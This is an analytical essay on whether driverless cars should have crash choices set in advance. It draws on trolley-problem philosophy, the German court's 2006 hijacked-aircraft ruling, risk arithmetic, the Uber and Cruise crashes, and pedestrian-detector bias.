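Lin illustrates premeditation with a car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit the car from behind, which would cause the car's passenger a minor injury such as whiplash. The car is programmed to avoid the collision, so it turns right and leaves the truck a clear path to the children. Lin's comparison with premeditated homicide applies if the programmer foresaw such deaths; otherwise, the charge could be gross negligence.

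Neither description fits a programmer who knows that dodging rear-end collisions will occasionally cause harm, and who has compared that harm with the injuries that dodging prevents. An engineer who designs a motorway junction is in much the same position, since somebody will eventually die there. Planning an act in advance can make it worse if it is already wrong, but doesn't make a permissible act wrong. The complaint about premeditation therefore works only if one of the other complaints establishes that the act was wrong.

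Targeting someone is closer to sacrificing them than fixing the choice in advance is. Goodall's examples, in which a car hits the safer vehicle or the helmeted motorcyclist, both involve targeting. Lin points out that a car designed to protect its own occupants should instead hit the lightest thing available. In each case, the car's makers have chosen a kind of target. The motorcyclist is the clearest example, because the car hits that rider for being more likely to survive.

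Some invented numbers show why this is troubling. Suppose a fleet gets into 100 accidents in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. The collision kills 30 per cent of riders with helmets and 50 per cent of those without. Cars that ignore helmets hit each kind of rider 50 times and kill 15 with helmets and 25 without, or 40 in all. Cars that minimise deaths hit the helmeted rider every time and kill 30. Ten fewer people die, but deaths among the careful riders double and the careless ones escape unhurt. Lin adds that riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid being hit. That seems unlikely unless such accidents make up a noticeable part of a rider's risk, because a helmet still helps in every other crash. But the policy is unfair to careful riders even if they all keep wearing helmets.

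One human driver may veer towards a helmeted rider and the next may veer the other way, whereas a fleet running the same software makes the same choice each time. Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar, has argued that ethical frameworks which examine one crash at a time overlook the combined effects of these choices, which can add up to structural discrimination that the law may fail to recognise. The repetition matters because the burden keeps falling on the same group. If each car tossed a coin instead, the fleet would still be repeating one rule. Helmeted riders would no longer be at a standing disadvantage, but ten more people would die.

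The remaining objection concerns the person in the car. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving worried that people in life-or-death situations would lose their autonomy and become "heteronomous", meaning subject to rules that somebody else has made. It also feared a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct way to die. Lin gives an example in which a school bus with 28 children comes round a bend on a cliff road, partly in the car's lane. If a crash would give each of the 30 people involved a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is ten, against one if the car drives off the cliff. The person in the car might have chosen the cliff anyway, but Lin objects to a machine choosing it without that person's consent, or even their knowledge that it could happen.

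Disclosure, which Lin recommends, would partly answer this objection. A buyer who knows what the car will do and still rides in it has made a decision, though a limited one. The objection also applies only to drivers, because they would lose control they now have. Pedestrians have never decided what an approaching driver will do, and bus passengers already leave such decisions to someone else.

### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

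The strongest legal support for the charge comes from a case about aeroplanes. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed after the authorities met his demands. Two years later, in response to that incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, but only if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

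Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision of the Aviation Security Act that authorised shooting down aircraft, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). They had standing because they flew often. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the court declared the provision void because the constitution did not let the federation use military weapons for disaster relief, and because shooting down a plane carrying innocent passengers and crew violates their right to life in conjunction with human dignity.

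The reasoning about dignity starts from the situation of the people on board. They are trapped, they cannot influence what happens, and the hijackers are already using them as objects. A state that shoots them down to save others also treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation, and denies them the value that every human being has in their own right. The Court then rejected several ways round this conclusion:

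- It called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It held that the law protects a life equally however little of it remains, so it does not matter that the passengers may be about to die anyway.
- It refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon, because that view turns them into things.
- It accepted that the state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

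The Court also heard evidence on how much a minister could know. A pilots' association testified that information from interceptor aircraft is vague even in ideal weather, and that the hijackers' aims could usually only be guessed at until the end. The Court treated this uncertainty as a further reason against the law. The argument from dignity does not depend on it, since the Court would have protected the passengers even if they were certain to die.

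The Court treated an aircraft carrying only attackers differently. The attackers have created the danger and can end it at any time by giving up their plan, so holding them responsible for the consequences respects them as people who make choices. The Court would have upheld the law in such cases, but the federation lacked the power to pass it.

This judgment gives opponents of pre-set choices considerable support. Parliament wrote its rule before anyone could know who would be on a hijacked plane, and this did not sway the Court. But the comparison has weak points. Although the Court described the killing as a means, the air force only needs to destroy the plane, and the plan would work just as well if the passengers had all parachuted out. In Foot's terms, their deaths are foreseen, not intended. The Court seems to object less to anyone's intention than to the state itself deciding to dispose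 of innocent lives.

The air force can choose not to shoot down a hijacked plane, in which case the hijackers do the killing, whereas a car that can no longer stop will injure someone whichever way it steers. Kirchmair thinks the two cases are fundamentally different and that hijacked planes tell us little about cars. He argues that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights gives harm minimisation a prominent role, possibly even where lives must be offset against each other. The Court's last point is a reason for caution about that argument, because a duty to protect life does not itself show which means are lawful. Kirchmair still has to explain why a car may steer towards the smaller group when the air force may not shoot down the plane. The best explanation available is probably that the car cannot avoid injuring someone.

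### Would everyone have agreed beforehand?

Another reply concerns the time at which a rule is judged. Lin had raised a doubt about safer cars in general. If they cut American road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived, which looks like trading some lives for others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, answer that this is a mistake, because whether an action serves someone's interests depends on the risk when the decision is made. If a traveller flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is much safer than going by boat, the decision was prudent even if the plane crashes.

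Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply the same reasoning to windscreens. A modern glued-in windscreen can delay rescuers long enough for an injured person to bleed to death. Having one was still in that person's interest, because before the accident it made survival more likely. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who are not utilitarians, hold that a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights for the benefit of others, however large the benefit. But they argue that a measure that lowers everyone's risk violates nobody's rights. If it raises the risk for an identifiable group, they say, the rights objection returns.

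The Ethics Commission applied this argument to programming that minimises the number of victims. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest. It thought such a program could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

An invented town of one million people shows how much depends on the condition. Nearly everyone there both rides in cars and walks, in similar amounts, and a few people never ride. With human drivers, six occupants and four pedestrians die each year. The town can replace them with cars running one of three programs:

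| | Human drivers | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants killed | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrians killed | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total killed | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Yearly risk for someone who rides and walks | 10 in a million | 6 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| Yearly risk for someone who never rides | 4 in a million | 5 in a million | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

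Program A saves four lives a year and lowers a typical resident's risk of death from ten to six in a million. Even a typical resident who ends up among the five dead pedestrians had good reason to want it. Someone who never rides did not, because that person's risk rises from four to five in a million. For someone who rides *r* times as much as the average, the risk per million is 6*r* + 4 with human drivers and *r* + 5 with Program A. The program lowers the risk only if 5*r* is greater than 1, so anyone who rides less than a fifth as much as the average is worse off.

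Program B also leaves six people dead but lowers everyone's risk, so we cannot tell from the total whether a program passes the test. If engineers could not build B, the town would have to choose between A and C. Only C lowers everyone's risk, but one more person would die each year under C than under A. Anyone who relies on the ex ante reply has to accept that extra death each year or give up the condition.

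The reply fails whenever designers can say in advance who will lose. Doctors do not know which healthy child will react badly to a vaccine, and if they did, they would exempt that child. The town knows who never rides, but it cannot exempt them from traffic. Many of them may be too young, too poor or too ill to use a car. Taken literally, the phrase "in equal measure" would rule out even Program B, which cuts the typical resident's risk by four in a million and the non-rider's by one. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's weaker condition, that no identifiable group's risk should rise, is easier to defend, but it still needs a limit on how finely to divide people into groups. Without one, critics could probably find a resident whose street became more dangerous, and no safety measure would pass.

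The strength of the ex ante reply also depends on what the town compares a program with. Compared with human drivers, B is better for everyone. But moving from A to B shifts two deaths a year from pedestrians to occupants. People who never ride gain and those who mostly ride lose, so appealing to everyone's interests can't settle which program to choose. The ex ante reply is therefore a strong defence of replacing human drivers with safer machines, but a much weaker defence of choosing one program over another that is equally safe overall, and most disputes about pre-set choices are of this second kind.

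### When lower risk is not enough

A program can lower everyone's risk and still seem wrong. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls an example that the philosopher Frances Kamm published in 1996. Someone must program a self-driving ambulance either to always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that means running into pedestrians, or never to hit pedestrians for the sake of speed. Suppose that in a town of a million people, the first setting saves five patients a year and kills one pedestrian, and that every resident is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian. That setting lowers each resident's yearly risk of death by four in a million, so it easily passes the ex ante test.

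In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers a similar case, in which a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the car will crush the pedestrian if it carries on. Woollard thinks that the car must stop and that any ethics of driverless cars that allowed it to continue would be "utterly implausible". If that is right, lower risk for everyone is not sufficient to justify the harm. *Trolley problem and aggression* describes a similar view held by the philosopher Guido Pincione, who sets two conditions for turning the trolley. One is that turning it is in the ex ante interest of each threatened person, and the other concerns how the harm comes about.

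Woollard explains the verdict by the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In one example, Bob, who is dying of a snakebite, can reach hospital only by pushing a boulder out of the road and onto Victor, who is trapped on the slope below. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could block it with his car but would then reach hospital too late. Most people think that Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on. Woollard argues that our bodies belong to us only if other people may not intrude on them and we do not always have to put them at other people's service.

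Woollard doubts that this distinction, which was made for people, can be applied to machines unchanged. Lightning does harm without violating anyone's rights. A human driver who is too frightened to swerve does harm even without moving, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. Nobody yet has quite that relation to a driverless car, so society may have to adopt a convention about who counts as doing what the car does. Woollard insists only that the convention must protect people from being run over.

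Permission to allow harm changes more when a car has no driver. An empty car has no body that it could be entitled to keep out of danger, so the law might reasonably require it to drive into the path of a threat to save someone. If there is a passenger inside, the car would carry that person into danger without the passenger doing anything, and the question is whether its makers may do that to someone. A human driver's permission to stay out of the way therefore becomes, in a driverless car, a passenger's protection against being used.

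The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not support the charge of sacrifice in most unavoidable crashes. If the car will hit either one person or five, it does harm in both cases, so it is in the position of Foot's tram driver, who should do the least injury possible. The distinction matters when the car could avoid doing any harm by stopping. Lin's junction is harder to classify. Lin compares the car's departure to taking away someone's shield against gunfire, which would be killing. But the children did not own the car that was shielding them, and on Woollard's account ownership affects whether removing a shield counts as doing harm.

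Considering intention gives a similar result. The usual test is whether the plan would still work if the victim escaped. If a car swerves towards one person to avoid five, its plan would still work if that person jumped clear, and the same is true of the car that chooses the helmeted rider. Neither maker needs anyone to be hurt. Woollard discusses an example from the philosopher Geoff Keeling in which the plan would fail if the victim escaped. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a driverless car can save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and deflecting the skid. The collision is what saves the crowd, so the motorcyclist is an instrument in the sense that worried the German court. A rule that only told the car to minimise deaths would require this, and the people who wrote it might never have thought of such a case.

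Some philosophers would instead distinguish redirecting an existing threat from killing in other ways. Kamm (2024) asks whether one may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a small country town, even if one may not kill people in other ways to save the city. A swerving car looks like a redirected threat, whereas Keeling's car starts a new one.

All these distinctions rest on judgments about particular cases. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, treats the trolley problem as a paradox and thinks machine ethicists should give such judgments little weight. If Königs is right, Woollard's verdict about the pedestrian loses some force and the ruthless ambulance becomes easier to defend. But few people would want to live near such an ambulance, and it is hard to say what besides these judgments could count as evidence that a rule is unjust.

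### Before or after the victim is known

The same disagreement appears within contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up, but they disagree about when to measure an objection. In the ex ante version, a person's objection to a risk shrinks with its probability, so someone facing a one-in-a-million chance of death has only a small complaint. The ex post version measures the objection by the loss that somebody eventually suffers, however unlikely it was for that person.

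Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends the ex ante version, illustrates the difference with two vaccines for a million children facing a deadly virus. One is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of none, so about 1,000 will die. The ex post version favours the first vaccine, because each child who dies would lose far more than any child left with a paralysed leg. Yet a parent thinking only of their own child could sensibly choose the second, and Frick thinks a health authority may choose it for all the children.

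In the town, the ex post version gives no clear result on the charge of sacrifice. Somebody dies under human drivers and under every program, so the worst individual loss is always the same. A contractualist would need another way to break the tie, and counting the dead is an obvious one. The ex ante version is more useful to the people who never ride, because it gives them a complaint that Program A makes their position worse. The complaint is weak, however, since the program adds only a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

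Frick accepts a limit that matters more for cars. A society might lower everyone's risk of disease by choosing people at random for lethal medical experiments. Before the draw, the scheme benefits everyone, but afterwards someone has to kill a known person, who has an overwhelming objection. Frick therefore requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable when people carry it out. This rules out the lottery but allows the vaccine, because nobody makes a further choice after the injection.

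A driverless car could be classed either way. Its makers can say that, like the doctors, they make no further decision after releasing it. Their critics can reply that the car calculates again with a particular person in front of it, and that its makers could have told it to spare that person. The example of the ruthless ambulance makes this reply appealing. If a human crew would have to stop for the pedestrian, it seems too convenient that a company could avoid that duty by building an ambulance with no crew. But when every option injures someone, a human driver would have no such duty for the makers to avoid, and their comparison with the vaccine is more convincing.

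### Who created the danger?

Trolley cases assume that everyone on the track is equally innocent, which is often untrue of people on a road. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines three men who are racing each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks steering towards the one man would be wrong, even though it would save three, because the three are responsible for the danger. In another case, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road. They had no way of knowing it was open to traffic, so they keep their full moral protection against harm, and the driver should save the larger number.

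Kauppinen argues that people become liable to bear the risk if they acted voluntarily, could have known that their action might create such a situation, and could have avoided it without unreasonable burden. Someone who is liable has no right not to suffer the harm, but that does not mean they deserve it. This distinction partly answers the philosopher John Harris, who, as Nyholm recounts, fears that cars will "punish" people and condemn them to death. Kauppinen isn't proposing a punishment, though the difference may matter little to the person who is hit.

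The principle has an unwelcome consequence for car owners. Suppose a well-maintained driverless car goes out of control through freak circumstances and can either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or go into a ravine. Its user did nothing blameworthy, but chose to travel in a heavy machine that might endanger others, while the woman only lay on the grass. Kauppinen concludes that designers should by default direct the greater risk towards the user. Since the user's responsibility is slight, the car might choose between the two by a weighted lottery.

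Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin see the unlucky user differently, as someone who did only what every other user does. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but suspects that its effect is less direct, for example that it leads us to regard the car's actions as the user's. The Ethics Commission would not oblige car users to give up their lives for others, but it also held that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

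Kauppinen's condition about unreasonable burden makes a blanket rule against users hard to justify. Someone who cannot walk, or who is being driven to hospital, had no reasonable alternative, and a child in the back seat may have had no choice at all. The principle is equally hard to apply to people outside the car. The car would have to distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake, which Kauppinen thought impossible for present and near-future vehicles. Better perception could change that, but whenever a car wrongly judged someone reckless, an innocent person would lose protection. Kauppinen considered this difficulty a reason to restrict automated driving where cars mix with human drivers and pedestrians.

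Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, draw a cruder distinction, between people involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. They argue that using it is better, both ethically and practically, than minimising harm alone. The distinction is workable because a car can often tell whether someone is on the pavement. But it can be unjust, since it would still treat the lost marathon runners as involved.

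### Traits, numbers and total risk

The charge of sacrifice is strongest against rules that select people by personal traits. In Lin's example, a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and will kill both if it goes straight. Lin argues that choosing by age is the same kind of discrimination as choosing by race or religion, even though the girl may seem to have more to lose. He adds that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its members to avoid all of these. The ex ante reply does not defend a rule based on race or sex, because the losers are known from the start.

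Age is a more awkward case, since people who reach old age have been young. A rule favouring the young might be in the interest of a child born today, who would be safer when young and at greater risk when old. People who are already old when the rule begins would face only the greater risk. Helmets differ from age because the car uses them to estimate injury, not to judge the rider's worth. Helmeted riders still have a fair complaint, because their risk is higher than it would be under a program that ignores helmets.

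The charge of sacrificing someone applies only partly to rules based on numbers. It is fair when the car could stop and harm nobody itself, when it would use someone's body to block a threat, or when it would steer onto a bystander to save the people who caused the danger. The charge is much weaker when the car is bound to hit someone and everybody was equally likely to be in the smaller group. The Ethics Commission refused to offset lives against one another, but it could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Even a rule based only on numbers consistently disadvantages people who usually walk or cycle alone, because it always favours the larger group.

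Not every harm should be counted, either. Kauppinen would not let a driver permanently damage a cyclist's arm to stop a rockslide from crushing a thousand parked cars, however much the damage would cost. On this view, one first excludes harms too minor to weigh against the most serious one, then adds up the rest.

Rules that reduce total risk, such as driving more slowly past parked cars or braking earlier, are the hardest to describe as sacrifice. Some people will die who would otherwise have lived, as happens with glued-in windscreens, but nobody chose them, and nearly everyone is safer. The objection that someone is being sacrificed applies only if the rule leaves some group worse off than before, as Program A does. Even if Program A consisted only of ordinary settings for speed and following distance, with no instructions about whom to hit, the people in the town who never ride would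 still be entitled to object to it.

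## Why would immature technology make an early choice worse?

A rule that is fair in principle can still do harm if a car applies it to the wrong situation. In 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving found that no system could reliably assess an accident's impact. It still put people before property because engineers could build that rule at once. It did not extend this reasoning to choices between one human life and another. Such choices depend on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, and the commission thought nobody could program them in a way that was "ethically unquestionable".

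The two positions are compatible if we consider how much harm a mistake would do. If a car mistakes a plastic bag for a child and swerves into an empty parked van, it usually damages only the vehicles. If it mistakes some rubbish for five children and swerves into a pedestrian, it kills someone when no one was in danger. How good the sensors need to be therefore depends on what the rule makes the car do when they are wrong.

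### How far the technology has come

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) reviews research up to 2024 in its latest version. It reports that self-driving cars seemed to handle standard driving safely enough, and that robotaxis were operating in San Francisco, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. But the robotaxis still blocked traffic and sometimes needed human help. Only a few privately owned models could legally drive themselves, with restrictions such as a top speed of 95 km/h, and their drivers had to be ready to take over. The review traces the main shortcomings to how the cars understand the scene and make decisions.

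A rule about harm also requires a forecast of who will be injured and how badly. The crash curves that Geisslinger and colleagues used give an average for many people rather than a prediction for one person. In 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues were still setting by hand the uncertainty assigned to other road users. Companies may have better unpublished models, but the public evidence is still far from the reliable assessment that the commission found missing.

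Injury forecasts are also harder to check than perception. Engineers can test a pedestrian detector on photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. They can't test a choice between two crashes this way, because the car takes only one path and nobody finds out what would have happened on the other. Crash tests and simulations can help to some extent, but somebody has to judge how closely they match real crashes.

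### When false reports outnumber real cases

An example with invented numbers shows how accurate the software would have to be. Suppose a fleet of cars goes through a million emergencies in which a car has to brake or swerve hard. In ten of them, the car will kill five people unless it swerves and kills one. The makers have written a rule that the car should swerve in these cases. If the software recognises all ten, the rule saves 50 people and kills ten, a net gain of 40 lives.

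Now suppose that once in every 10,000 events the software reports this pattern when it isn't there, perhaps because of a reflection or a picture of a crowd on the side of a bus. That makes about 100 false reports. Each time, the car swerves, saving nobody and killing one person who would have been unhurt. The rule saves 40 lives in the real cases and kills 100 people in the false ones, so 60 more people die than without it.

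| False reports | People killed by mistake | Net effect of the rule | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 events | 100 | 60 lives lost | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 25,000 events | 40 | None | 20 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 events | 10 | 30 lives saved | 50 per cent |

Software that raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 events sounds excellent. But real cases are so much rarer that only ten of its 110 reports are true. The rule breaks even when the false reports kill as many people as the real cases save:

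*false-report rate × deaths per false report = real-case rate × net lives saved per case*

If each false report causes one death, that gives (10 ÷ 1,000,000) × 4, or one false report in 25,000 events. If the software recognised only half of the real cases, the rule would save 20 lives instead of 40, and the limit would fall to one false report in 50,000 events. But if the person in the car's new path survived six times out of ten, the rule would save 46 lives and cause 40 deaths, even at the original error rate.

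A bigger fleet would not change the result. Millions of cars will encounter more of the rare cases, as Kirchmair expects, but false reports will increase in the same proportion. If this fleet went through ten million events, the rule would save 400 lives and cause 1,000 deaths.

A more careful designer could program the car to swerve only when its confidence in a report is high enough. If *q* is the probability that the report is true, swerving saves an average of 4*q* lives and loses an average of 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile only when *q* is above one fifth. This rule could do better than both the simple rule and no rule. But it depends on the software's confidence being accurate, and software can assign 90 per cent confidence to reports that are true 9 per cent of the time. Checking its accuracy would also take a great many emergencies. Even 75,000 in a row without a false report would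 give only 95 per cent confidence that the rate of false reports was below one in 25,000. A later section covers how long such testing takes.

The example shows that even a well-intentioned maker needs good estimates of both rates before writing a rule of this kind. It does not prove that such a rule would kill more people than it saved, because that depends on the numbers.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

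Uber's engineers had to deal with false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian:

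| Seconds before impact | What the software made of her | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still, then continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stay still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still, then continue along the next lane |
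| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Move into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a designated crossing.

The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The engineers had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to step in, although nothing alerted her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed only if that could still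 prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began, based on the speeds the NTSB lists. Steady braking from there at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 mph. The real benefit would have been smaller, because this estimate leaves out the time brakes take to build up force and a separate limit on how abruptly the software could apply them. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the car's radar and Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

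The NTSB put the main blame on the operator, not the software. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road, since she had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of operators, the state's lack of oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross. Tests had found drugs in the pedestrian's blood that can impair judgement.

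Uber knew that pedestrians might jaywalk but had not designed its software to account for this. Its test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-road, and their training covered jaywalking.

Uber added the delay to prevent false alarms from triggering the brakes, and as a result its car did not brake in time for a real hazard. The delay was not a rule about whom to harm, so the crash is only indirect evidence about such rules. But it suggests that telling a car to do less is not a safe way to deal with unreliable sensors.

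### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi's rule about what to do after a collision made a crash in San Francisco much worse. A woman was crossing a street against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

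Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent traced the dragging to the software's mistake about which part of the taxi had hit the woman. Cruise had programmed the taxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, and to pull over out of traffic after a less serious side collision. The software located an impact by where it had last tracked the object. The woman was so low and so close that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and the taxi tried to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not accept this as a place to stop.

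Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The taxi followed its instructions, and Cruise had written the right one for a person in front of the car, but the software put the crash in the wrong category. Opponents of pre-set choices fear the same kind of failure, in which a sensible rule does harm because the machine misclassifies the case. Exponent added that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

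The Ethics Commission had asked for something similar to Cruise's pull-over. One of its rules is that in an emergency a vehicle must reach a "safe condition" without human help. Engineers call much the same idea a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Leaving the traffic lane is probably sensible after most minor bumps. But Koopman argues that a car that has probably just struck a pedestrian and lost track of her should not move again until a remote operator has at least had the chance to intervene. The woman's legs were visible to one side camera throughout. The taxi stopped only because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

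Exponent and Koopman differ over whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. Koopman, using figures from the same investigation, says the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking when she entered its lane. She was then about 6.6 metres away, and the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph. If its brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed it at 0.9 times the force of gravity, it would have needed about 6.3 metres to stop. With a margin that small, a slightly longer delay or a slightly more slippery road would determine whether the taxi stopped in time.

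Much of the damage to Cruise came from how it handled the aftermath. In meetings the next day, staff tried to show regulators a video that included the dragging, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees had heard about it by then. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless vehicles. Cruise soon paused its driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems to change their software. California's utilities regulator also demanded that Cruise show why it should not be penalised, and it offered to pay $75,000 to settle.

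According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, and the federal justice department and securities regulator opened inquiries. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

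Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Because so much of the penalty followed from Cruise's lack of candour, the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a company whose only fault was a badly designed rule.

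### How errors can pick victims

In both crashes, the software failed to keep track of a person at the crucial moment. If it fails this way more often with some kinds of people than with others, those people will face more risk even though no rule mentions them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. They had people label the pedestrians by sex and apparent age, and used existing labels for skin tone in the one set of images that had them. They then calculated each detector's miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians that it failed to find. The latest revision gives these averages:

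| Group | Missed |
|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% |
| Children | 43.89% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.15% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.71% |
| Men at night | 33.20% |
| Women at night | 36.57% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. This gap, about 20 percentage points, is by far the largest, and it widens to about 25 points at night. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. On average, the detectors missed men and women about equally often by day.

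The difference by skin tone is not statistically significant on average. Three of the detectors did show a significant difference, but those three missed light-skinned people more often. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* reported that detection was just over 7.5 per cent more accurate for light-skinned people, but the revision has since replaced that figure.

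More accurate detectors still missed children more often than adults. Faster RCNN, one of the most accurate, missed about 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. PRNet, the least accurate for adults, missed about 45 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children. Faster RCNN was therefore five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, while PRNet was less than one and a half times as likely. A company that judged maturity by average accuracy could think its system was ready when it still missed a much larger share of children than adults.

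Suppose a car must hit either an adult on the left or a child on the right. Its makers want to treat everyone equally, so it tosses a coin if it sees both people or neither, and steers towards the side that looks empty if it sees only one. If it misses 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children, it would hit the child about 60 per cent of the time. A rule to spare children would help, but the car would still hit the child about a quarter of the time because it sometimes fails to see the child.

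These figures probably overstate what happens on a real road. Li and colleagues tested research software on single images, whereas a car's cameras take many successive images of a pedestrian, and the car may also have lidar and radar. Their images included only 591 labelled children and 19,524 adults. But extra sensors do not necessarily remove the problem. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which detectors that add thermal images generalised poorly because their training data was unbalanced.

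Human drivers give way differently depending on a pedestrian's race and sex, and the same 2026 study tests whether language models and vision-language models do too. According to its title, cars driven by language models can inherit the bias. Cars decide whether to give way far more often than they face an unavoidable crash, so even a small bias in giving way could affect many more people than a rule for unavoidable crashes would.

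### Do early choices harden?

If an early choice may turn out to be wrong, it matters how easily people can reverse it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but know little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

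A government that decided in 2017 how driverless cars should weigh passengers' safety against pedestrians' would have met little resistance, since hardly anyone owned one. But it would have been guessing how well the cars could detect their surroundings. If it waits until millions of people own them, it will know much more, but it will also have far more people to persuade.

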